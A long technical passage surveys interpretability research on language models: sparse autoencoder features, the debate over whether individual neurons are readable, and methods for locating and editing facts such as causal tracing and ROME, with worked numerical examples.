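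The researchers did offer evidence that features exist beyond one autoencoder. They trained a second transformer from different starting weights, trained an autoencoder on it, and looked for matching features. The Arabic feature had a counterpart whose activations correlated with its own at 0.91, and features for Hebrew and for DNA sequences had counterparts at 0.92. This is a harder test than retraining only the autoencoder, because the network changes too. But the researchers had picked these features because they were easy to analyse, so many other features may have no counterpart.

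They chose a sparse autoencoder over more powerful ways of finding sparse descriptions because those might extract features that the network itself could not. The autoencoder's encoder takes weighted sums and applies a ReLU, which is roughly what a layer of the network can do, so a later layer could also extract any feature that the encoder can.

The most direct evidence comes from changing a feature and observing the output. Subtracting the Arabic feature made the one-layer model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at a high value made the model produce Arabic text. The autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activations, not on the model's predictions, so the feature's effect on the output did not have to match its label.

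In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature responded to functions that add numbers. The researchers gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and set the feature to five times its usual maximum. The model then answered 3 instead of 2 and wrote that the function returns a sum. When they set a feature for errors in code to a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output of a faulty program as if the fault were not there.

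Such results show that the network's later layers respond to a direction as its label predicts, but not that the network treats the direction as one unit. A probe can find "red triangle" in a network that represents red and triangle separately, and pushing that network's activations in a direction halfway between the two would likewise make it behave as if it had seen a red triangle. Evidence from values several times the normal maximum is weaker still, because the network may never reach them on its own.

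Some features therefore belong to the network more clearly than others. There is good reason to think a learned feature belongs to the network if it reappears across runs, disappears when the network's weights are random, and has the expected effect on the output. For unstable features, the region they share belongs to the network, but the autoencoder largely determines how that region is divided into units. Even a feature that is stable at one autoencoder size may split into several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder.

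When the Arabic feature is strongly active, the text is almost certainly in Arabic script, which no single neuron in that model could establish. Weak activation is much weaker evidence. If the feature is inactive, the text may still be Arabic, because another feature may represent it instead or the information may be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

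## Are the neurons of large language models readable as they stand?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons in language models seemed unreadable. In 2026, several groups re-examined the neurons and found them easier to read than expected. Critics mostly accept the measurements but dispute what follows from them. Some of the measurements concern one half of the many-to-many criterion, how many neurons each input needs, while others concern the other half, how many contents each neuron helps represent.

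### A gate and a second signal

A transformer's neurons are in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), one per layer. Each block takes its input from the residual stream and adds its result back to it. In older networks, a neuron takes one weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function such as ReLU. In most current language models, it takes two sums and multiplies them. For an input x, its activation is

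a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are separate sets of weights. The first sum acts as a gate. SiLU multiplies a number z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to 0. The second sum can have either sign, and it has little effect unless the gate is open:

| Gate sum | Second sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
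| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

A strong activation can therefore be positive or negative. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed set of output weights and adds the result to the residual stream, so activations of −5.7 and 5.7 have opposite effects on what later layers receive. Different inputs produce these two activations, because the second sum must change sign between them. So researchers often describe the two sides, or poles, of a neuron separately. Some neurons seem to use only one pole. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B whose gate is open only when its activation is negative.

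### From 2% readable to 90%

Two studies from 2023 explain the earlier pessimism. OpenAI had one language model write explanations of another's neurons, then tested how well the explanations predicted the neurons' activations. Cammarata, who started the project, says that about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

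Cammarata's essay of October 2026 gives very different figures for Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's downloadable model. He estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor, related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He attributes most of the remaining apparent mixing to recursive generalization.

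The figures from 2023 and 2026 are not directly comparable because the models are different, the tools have improved, and Anthropic's ratings covered weak activations as well as strong ones. Counting weak activations also affects Cammarata's percentages. One neuron in his essay responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. About 97% of the neurons in the samples he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small and the figure is based only on strong activations.

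A poor tool can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. One tool listed several unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear.

Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles would have one main job in about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9). Even then, a neuron whose poles have different jobs serves two contents. Counting poles is harmless because an observer who sees the sign of the activation can tell the two contents apart, but the 90% figure can't be applied to neurons.

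It is also unclear what counts as detecting one thing. A commenter on *StefanHex's Shortform*, a page of short posts by the interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim, points out that a neuron for cat faces would respond to kittens, lions and drawings of Garfield, and that we call these one thing only because we already have the category. On this view, relabelling the cat-and-car neuron as a V-shape detector shows that people have a word for what it detects but reveals no objective property of the network.

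Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on such choices, for instance on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more. That may be right for a theory of how networks learn, but an observer also needs to know how precisely a label identifies what activated the neuron. "Sea travel" would cover more of the Titanic neuron's activations than "Titanic" does, but it would be less specific. The many-to-many criterion gives a definite answer only when the list of contents is fixed in advance, and the 90% figure is not based on such a list.

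### A verb traced to about a hundred neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs for a particular task, without judging what those neurons mean. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents" or "The athlete that the managers". Their metric was how far the score of the right verb form (*are*, *like*) exceeded that of the wrong one (*is*, *likes*). Each sentence has a counterpart in which the subject switches between singular and plural.

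To find the neurons responsible for the lead of *are* over *is*, researchers calculate how much each one contributes to it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and each extra unit of activation adds 0.4 to the lead. Its contribution is then (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8.

The 0.4 may itself change as the activation changes, so a common method called integrated gradients averages it over several points between the two activations. This took ten backward passes through the network in these experiments. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which takes a single pass. It holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their values for the current input, so every remaining step is a multiplication or addition. For SiLU, this means treating 1/(1 + e^(−z)) as a constant.

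The gate needs one more correction. If the gate's output is 2 and the second signal is 3, the activation is their product, 6. Removing either one would reduce the activation to zero, so a plain calculation would credit each with 6, or 12 in total. RelP halves the credit to 3 each, so the contributions again add up to 6.

Arora and colleagues then left the neurons with the largest contributions unchanged and set all the others to their average activation over the test sentences. For example, if the correct verb leads by 4 points in the whole model, by 0 with every neuron at its average, and by 3.8 with only the chosen neurons unchanged, the chosen neurons are 95% faithful. The researchers also did the reverse, setting the chosen neurons to their averages and leaving the rest unchanged, to check that the lead disappeared.

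Of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 did almost perfectly on both tests. It took about as many learned features from sparse autoencoders to do the same. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the dimensions of the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Circuits built from those dimensions had to be about 100 times larger. Fereidouni and colleagues also used a layer's output, so we can learn little about neurons from their comparison.

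The number of neurons is small partly because of how the test works. Setting a neuron to its average preserves whatever it does equally for all the sentences, such as helping to signal that a verb comes next. The chosen neurons are the ones that distinguish singular from plural, and producing the verb at all may take many more.

The test counts how many neurons are involved in representing one content. Even 100 is "many" in Hinton's sense, so the first half of the many-to-many criterion holds here. The test does not count how many other contents each of these neurons helps represent, which is the second half of the criterion.

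A second experiment gives some indication of those other contents. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons that contributed substantially to the answer, and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which an automated system had written for an earlier study. The 23 fell into six groups, including ones for Texas, for saying a capital and for saying "Austin". They then changed the activations of one group at a time, and the model's answer changed for every group except the one for "state". When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

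On most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron from the group for saying a capital made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Such a neuron clearly has a readable role. Of the two neurons in the Dallas group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so neither stands for Dallas. Dallas is distributed over neurons that also respond to other cities, and an observer can still make sense of them. However, the 23 neurons were chosen for being easy to describe, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

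### Keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096

Tigges and colleagues, who work at Goodfire with Cammarata, tested whether a model can process ordinary text without most of its activations. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer divides most of its neurons into groups called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and a shared expert runs on every token.

In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly activated, set the other 92.2% to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This supports Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations.

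An average loss can hide large effects on a few tokens. If the loss started at 2, a rise of 2.9% would add 0.058. Spread evenly across tokens, that would lower the probability of each correct token by about 6%. But the average would rise by the same amount if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and, for the other one, the probability of the correct token fell to about 1/330 of its former value.

*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* provides evidence that small activations can matter in this way. Negative inputs to a neuron's activation function fall in the range where a SiLU gate is nearly closed. Setting only these inputs to zero in a small, specially selected set of neurons sharply reduced performance on grammar tests. Doing the same to many more neurons outside the set left that performance largely intact.

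inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons it must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, which have no separate experts:

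| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Reading the labels of 286,000 neurons at one per second would take more than three days for a single token. A larger model may recognize more properties of each token, and would then need more neurons even if each represented only one property, so the rise with model size doesn't show that the neurons are mixed.

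The study also found that Goodfire's result depends on leaving out the shared expert. With the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the limit, which is still a small share but well above 7.8%.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the selectivity came from the sorting. This matters less to someone observing the running model, because a neuron never processes the tokens routed to other experts. The finding may also not apply to the model Goodfire tested, in which the choice of expert depends much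 less on what the token is.

### Few active neurons, many contents per neuron

Suppose 1,000 contents each activate 320 of 4,096 neurons. That makes 320,000 pairs of a content and a neuron, so the average neuron responds to about 78 contents. With 10,000 contents, it would respond to about 781. Even if each content activates only a small share of the neurons, the average neuron can still respond to many contents if there are enough of them.

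A token can be a noun, part of a French sentence and inside a quotation all at once, and each of these properties could have its own neurons. The calculation leaves this out because it treats each input as having only one content. Sparse activity is therefore compatible with either a local representation of properties or a thoroughly mixed one.

The sixteen coloured shapes make this concrete. In the colour-and-shape code, each object turns on two of eight units. Now take the same eight units, which form 28 pairs, and assign 16 of the pairs to the objects at random, so that each unit belongs to four of them:

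| Code | Units on per object | Objects per unit | What a unit's objects share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-and-shape | 2 of 8 | 4 | one colour or one shape |
| Random pairs | 2 of 8 | 4 | usually nothing |

Keeping only the two strongest units would not damage either code, so both would score the same on a test like Goodfire's. An observer can label every unit in the colour-and-shape code, but can describe a unit in the other code only by listing four unrelated objects.

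### Sorting a neuron's firings into modes

Tigges and colleagues studied what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They grouped similar cases into "modes". Two texts that seem unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in the network's computation for both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had a few, such as a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

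This is direct evidence about the second half of the many-to-many criterion, and better evidence than a label that a person finds natural. The groups come from how the network uses the neuron, which partly answers the complaint about human categories, but someone still has to decide how similar two cases must be to count as one mode. The contents are also defined after looking at the units, which always makes a network look more local. A single mode may still cover several cities or several kinds of voyage.

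Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic" and claim only that a neuron's important firings have a small set of functions. In two case studies, they examine how the model distinguishes a neuron's different meanings. An observer has to distinguish them too. When the Colorado neuron fires, the subject is probably Colorado, but the observer needs other neurons or the text to rule out a tornado.

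They also include baselines that replace single neurons with random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a 2013 study of image networks, by Szegedy and others, that found neurons no more interpretable than random mixtures. If random mixtures had equally few modes, the small number would reflect the text or the method of sorting, and there would be no reason to prefer neurons. Goodfire's headline figures cover only neurons, so they cannot show by themselves that neurons have fewer modes than random mixtures.

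There is good reason to expect single neurons to be sparser than random mixtures of neurons. The activations of a random mixture of many neurons roughly follow a bell curve, where the strongest 7.8% of values account for only about 38% of the sum of squares, so discarding the rest would remove most of the activity. Arora and colleagues' finding that MLP outputs need circuits 100 times larger than neurons do also supports this expectation. They attribute the difference to the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately and so gives single neurons a special status that mixtures lack. They also suggest that gates may have let newer models hold more features without making the neurons less sparse.

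### Predicting a neuron from its description

Goodfire used AI agents to experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. A second model then used the descriptions in three tests:

- It judged whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
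- It wrote new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The token-by-token test is the most demanding, because a description must capture how strongly the neuron fires, and its errors must leave the model's predictions mostly unchanged. If a passage written from the description activates the neuron very strongly, the description names something that drives the neuron. But a description of the Colorado neuron could pass this second test without mentioning tornadoes.

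The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because passages are easy to tell apart from random text. The description "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from random ones almost as well as "Titanic" would. Wrong picks can also outnumber correct ones when a neuron seldom fires. If a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires, then among 10,000 passages the judge correctly picks 95 and wrongly picks 495, so only 16% of the passages it picks would activate the neuron.

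Heap and colleagues showed that descriptions of learned features can score well even when a network's weights are random. Descriptions of neurons that respond to a single word could also score well in such a network, so tests of neuron descriptions would be more convincing if they included an untrained network for comparison.

### Which texts, and how many computations

The results also depend on the texts used in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and wants to see the tests repeated on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and puzzles whose rules a model must learn from the prompt itself. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary text might fail there. testingthewaters proposes that an explanation should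 be more informative about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt.

Heimersheim, who has worked at FAR.AI and Apollo Research, credits Cammarata with showing that some neurons are less mixed than people thought. He worries, however, that a neuron's strongest activations give a plausible but incomplete account of what it does. In a million tokens, 30,000 would be above a neuron's 97th percentile. If 1% of those served a second function and were as strong as the rest, there would be about a 60% chance that none appeared among the 50 strongest examples, and a higher chance if they were weaker. Sorting activations into modes guards against this better than reading the top examples, and it uncovered the rare tornado mode.

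Heimersheim's main objection is that language models seem to perform more separate computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons. He sees no way for them to do this if each neuron has one meaning, and expects computations to be spread over many neurons. He also gives little weight to Cammarata's image network with a layer of only ten neurons, because he thinks superposition works well only with large numbers of neurons. He wrote this before Goodfire's technical paper appeared and said the paper might change his mind in either direction. Cammarata has acknowledged that some people took his claims too far, according to *Media Monitor*.

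Linsefors disagrees with Heimersheim about the neurons. One reason is that a method for splitting a network's weights into working parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons, so the parts did not need to share neurons by superposition. This evidence depends on whether the method found all the parts. She also doubts that correcting the errors from interference would be worth the resources the network would have to use. Heimersheim's evidence depends on how one counts computations, since two facts that use different combinations of the same readable neurons could count as two computations or as one general procedure.

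*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) provides some evidence for such combinations. It divides the MLP activations of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 into small groups of neurons that are active together. These groups matched human concepts and worked better than sparse autoencoders for steering the models. Related concepts shared some combinations of neurons, so the mapping is many-to-many, but the sharing follows meaning, as it does when Dallas and Houston share a neuron. An observer can learn the general subject from one such neuron, but needs the rest of the group to identify the specific concept.

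## Where a language model keeps a fact

Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a language model predicts "Seattle". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so it must come from the model's weights. Researchers have spent years trying to find which weights hold such a fact and whether they can change it without changing other facts. What they find depends largely on whether they look at what makes a neuron fire or what the neuron then adds to the prediction.

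### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and output weights wᵢ, the layer adds

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

to the residual stream (some models also add a constant). Because the output weights are fixed, a neuron can add or subtract more or less of its wᵢ, but nothing else.

A neuron therefore has two relations to content. Its input weights determine which texts make it fire, and its output weights determine what it contributes when it does. Here is an invented example with four neurons:

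| Question | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the song *Imagine*? | on | | on | |
| Who wrote the song *Yesterday*? | | on | on | |
| Who wrote the fourth Gospel? | on | | | on |
| Who wrote the Letter to the Romans? | | on | | on |
| **What the neuron adds** | John | Paul | Beatles | Bible |

The relation between questions and neurons is many-to-many, since each question activates two neurons and each neuron is active for two questions. But the relation between neurons and what they add is one-to-one. An observer who knows only that neuron 1 fires for a pop song and a Gospel might call it polysemantic, but it fires for both because it adds "John", which is the answer to both questions. In a real model, the second relation could be only nearly one-to-one, since several neurons may add the same word.

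### Layers as key-value memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed treating each neuron as a small memory. The neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and its output weights are a value that the layer adds to its output in proportion to how well the key matches.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a language model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each. For ten randomly chosen neurons in each layer, graduate students read the 25 passages that activated the neuron most and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the passages often shared their last word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a subject, such as television shows. A typical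 neuron thus responded to several patterns even among the passages that activated it most, though some of these patterns may have been variants of one another.

Geva and colleagues read the values by comparing each neuron's output weights with the vectors the model uses to choose its next word, which ranks all the words by how much the neuron favours them. They then checked whether the top word was the one that followed the passage that activated the neuron most. It almost never was in the lowest ten layers. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is still low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The comparison assumes that all layers represent words in the same way, which the researchers admitted was naïve.

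Knowing which word each neuron in a layer scores highest would not be enough to work out the layer's prediction. In at least about 68% of the passages tested, the word that scored highest in a layer's output was not the top-scoring word of any single neuron in it. Suppose one neuron gives Boston 3 points and Seattle 2, and another gives Denver 3 and Seattle 2. Seattle has the highest total, with 4 points, although neither neuron scores it highest.

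The key-value view is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares key-value memories with learned features and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

### The search for knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts. They gave BERT, a model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scored each neuron's effect on the probability of the right answer using integrated gradients, with 20 steps between zero and the neuron's normal activation. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, then discarded any that did not recur across most differently worded prompts for the same fact.

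This left 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact on average. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of them, and two facts of different kinds shared 0.09. The number per fact was small partly because the researchers adjusted their cut-off until the average fell between two and five.

The neurons do affect the answers. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose neurons by high activation alone, setting them to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%. A 29% drop would take a probability of 60% to about 43%, which could still leave the right answer as the most probable one. Much of what made the right answers probable must therefore have come from elsewhere.

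The neurons were also shared between facts. The study covered 27,738 facts with an average of 4.13 neurons each, which makes about 114,600 fact-neuron pairs. BERT has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all, so the average neuron would serve about three of these facts. The neurons involved were concentrated in the top layers, so each of them would serve more than that on average. The relation is many-to-many even with a cut-off that keeps only a few neurons per fact.

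### Following the Space Needle through the model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced where information about a fact passes through a model. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. Suppose the prompt asks where the Space Needle is, and the model answers "Seattle" in the first, normal run. In the second run, the researchers add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the original activations at one place, such as a single layer at a single token. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activations carry information about the fact. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.

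Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations of layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Around that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the outputs of attention, which moves information between tokens, recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve stored information about a subject as soon as the model has processed its name, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

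The later stage also has several parts. *Summing Up The Facts* (2024) examines how a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, contribute associations with the Colosseum, such as gladiators and Italy. Others contribute country names in general, and some do both. The model answers "Italy" because it fits both the subject and the question, so no single contribution has to contain the whole fact.

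### Rewriting one fact

Meng and colleagues next tried to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris by changing the output weights of one layer. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats these weights as a matrix memory, like the one that stored three patterns in eight units. The key is the whole pattern of activations k that the words "Space Needle" produce in the layer, and the value is the layer's whole output. Geva and colleagues instead treat each neuron as a separate memory.

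If W is the table of output weights, the layer currently produces Wk. The researchers first search for an output v* that would make the model answer "Paris", then change the weights to

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)dᵀ

Here d is a pattern with d · k = 1, so the new weights map k exactly to v*. The method computes d from statistics on which neurons are active together in Wikipedia text, so that the edit changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

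Suppose a layer has three neurons and each adds 1 to the score for Seattle. The Space Needle activates neurons 1 and 2, Pike Place Market activates 2 and 3, and Smith Tower activates 1 and 3. All three landmarks then get 2 points for Seattle. The pattern d = (½, ½, −½) has an overlap of 1 with the Space Needle's key and 0 with the other two. The edit has this effect:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
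|---|---|---|---|
| Adds to Seattle before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds to Paris before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds to Seattle after | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Adds to Paris after | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The Space Needle now gets 0 points for Seattle and 2 for Paris, while the other two landmarks still get 2 for Seattle and 0 for Paris. Although each neuron is active for two landmarks, the edit moves only the Space Needle. To do this, it changes all three neurons, including neuron 3, which the Space Needle doesn't activate. When there are many more facts than neurons, such an edit can keep the side effects small but can't eliminate them.

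The edit shifts every neuron's output along the same line, towards Paris for neurons 1 and 2 and towards Seattle for neuron 3. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), this regularity can help reveal which layer someone edited, and the edited weights can help identify the kind of fact that changed.

In ROME's own test with 10,000 statements, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards. This shows only that a layer can hold a new fact, since the old one may have been stored elsewhere.

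### Tracing does not predict where edits work

Meng and colleagues had used average tracing results to decide which layers to edit, so the success of ROME seemed to confirm the tracing. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 individual facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. They traced each fact, edited it at several layers, and measured how much each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, an edit at a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there.

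The tracing results did not predict editing success. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Some of this could be a ceiling effect. The average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation between facts for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same when they used rephrased prompts or measured the damage to related facts. They also tried three other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

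They suggest that an edit can override a fact without altering the place where the model stores it. Suppose layers 10 to 14 add 4 points to the score for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 points to "Paris" will make the model answer "Paris" even if the later layers still add their 4. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing can still correctly locate the information during recall, but a successful edit is poor evidence that it has.

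### One neuron for two Johns

In a November 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shone and Dunlap returned to single neurons and looked at what those neurons add. They wanted to answer three common objections: that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over too many neurons.

They put a neuron's output into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). To build the lens, researchers calculate how a small change in a layer's activations would change the final layer, then average the result over many texts. This gives a table J for each layer. Another table, U, converts the final layer's activations into a score for each word. For a neuron with output weights w, the word scores are

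U J w

Geva and colleagues had in effect left out J, which may be why they could make so little of the lower layers.

Shone and Dunlap's first example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It raises the score of "John" in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so its output weights point away from "John". For instance, if w gives "John" a score of −0.4, an activation of −5 adds 2 to the score of "John".

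The neuron looks polysemantic if we judge it by what makes it fire, but it has the same effect in both prompts. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several tests researchers use to decide whether a unit has one meaning, including whether it fires on a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role. A unit can pass one test and fail another, and this neuron seems to fail the first of these and pass the second.

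Shone and Dunlap checked a sample of cases for mixed outputs, in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once, and found them in about 1% of cases or fewer. This is evidence against output weights being arbitrary mixtures, because the words that such weights favour most would usually have nothing in common. But the check covers only what a neuron adds at one moment. A neuron could still add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative.

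The result also depends on the lens. Some contributions, such as those to grammar or layout, may not correspond to any word. The lens gives a neuron's typical effect, which may differ from its effect in a particular text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average. Shone and Dunlap therefore also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs.

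### The same output in different layers

To address the objection that representations change between layers, Shone and Dunlap took what a neuron adds in its own layer and added it in another. If the John neuron's output still makes "John" more likely when added several layers earlier, it has the same meaning there. They found that outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers.

This may help explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in almost any layer. If a contribution that favours Paris has much the same effect in most layers, it makes little difference which layer adds it. They had found their own explanation puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model. The two results are compatible if the order of the layers matters mainly for what neurons respond to. Moving a whole layer changes the inputs its neurons receive, whereas moving an output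 changes only where it enters the stream.

### Are distributed facts readable?

Shone and Dunlap also changed neurons to see when the model would get a fact wrong, and they usually had to change many. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model seemed to recall each fact by several paths through such concepts. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

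The facts count as distributed under the many-to-many criterion, since each involves many neurons and a neuron like the one for John takes part in many facts. Like the colour-and-shape code, they are readable through composition.

However, an observer who can identify the concepts cannot necessarily identify the fact. The label "John" alone fits a Gospel, a password tool and a Beatle. Adding "Bible" and "author" narrows the options, but the three labels together fit the Book of Revelation as well as the fourth Gospel. "Related to the fact" is also a loose standard, because someone who already knows the fact can connect it to many concepts. A stricter test would give a judge only the labels and ask which of several similar facts the model was recalling.

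The labels also describe only the output side of what the model has stored. The knowledge that John wrote the fourth Gospel depends on the link between the input weights, which make certain neurons respond to the question, and the output weights, which make them add "John". The output weights of neuron 2760 show that it adds "John", but not which questions the model would answer that way. Running the model on a question shows which neurons take part, but the observer has to think of the question first.

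*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. In detection, neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples but generally better than searches for keywords or similar text. Steering with neurons' output weights worked about as well as trained methods. This is what one would expect if neurons are cleaner in what they add than in what makes them fire, although detection and steering are different tasks, and neurons were compared with different methods in each.

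### Deleting a fact

Switching off the John neuron would be a poor way to delete the fact about the Gospel. Other neurons would probably still supply the answer, and every other fact that uses the John neuron would lose some support. Suppose 50 neurons each add 0.2 points to John's lead over the next answer. Switching off one reduces the lead from 10 points to 9.8, and removing the lead entirely means switching off all 50. That would do the most damage to other facts that use most of the same neurons, which are likely to be closely related facts, such as the authorship of Revelation.

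An edit like ROME's is more selective, because it changes the output for one pattern of activations and is designed to preserve the rest. But the edit can make the model output "Paris" without removing "Seattle". If other layers still support the old answer, a differently worded question or further training may bring it back. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap report that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are training methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge, appear to hide it instead.

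One way to check whether facts have been deleted from a model is to retrain it on a few of them and see whether the others return, as the omitted words did in Hinton's word network. If the others return, and the retrained facts contain no clues to them, the model had kept some information about the deleted facts. The deletion may be incomplete even if they don't return, because in a network with many spare weights, relearning some facts may do little to restore the others.

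## Networks trained to keep their units separate

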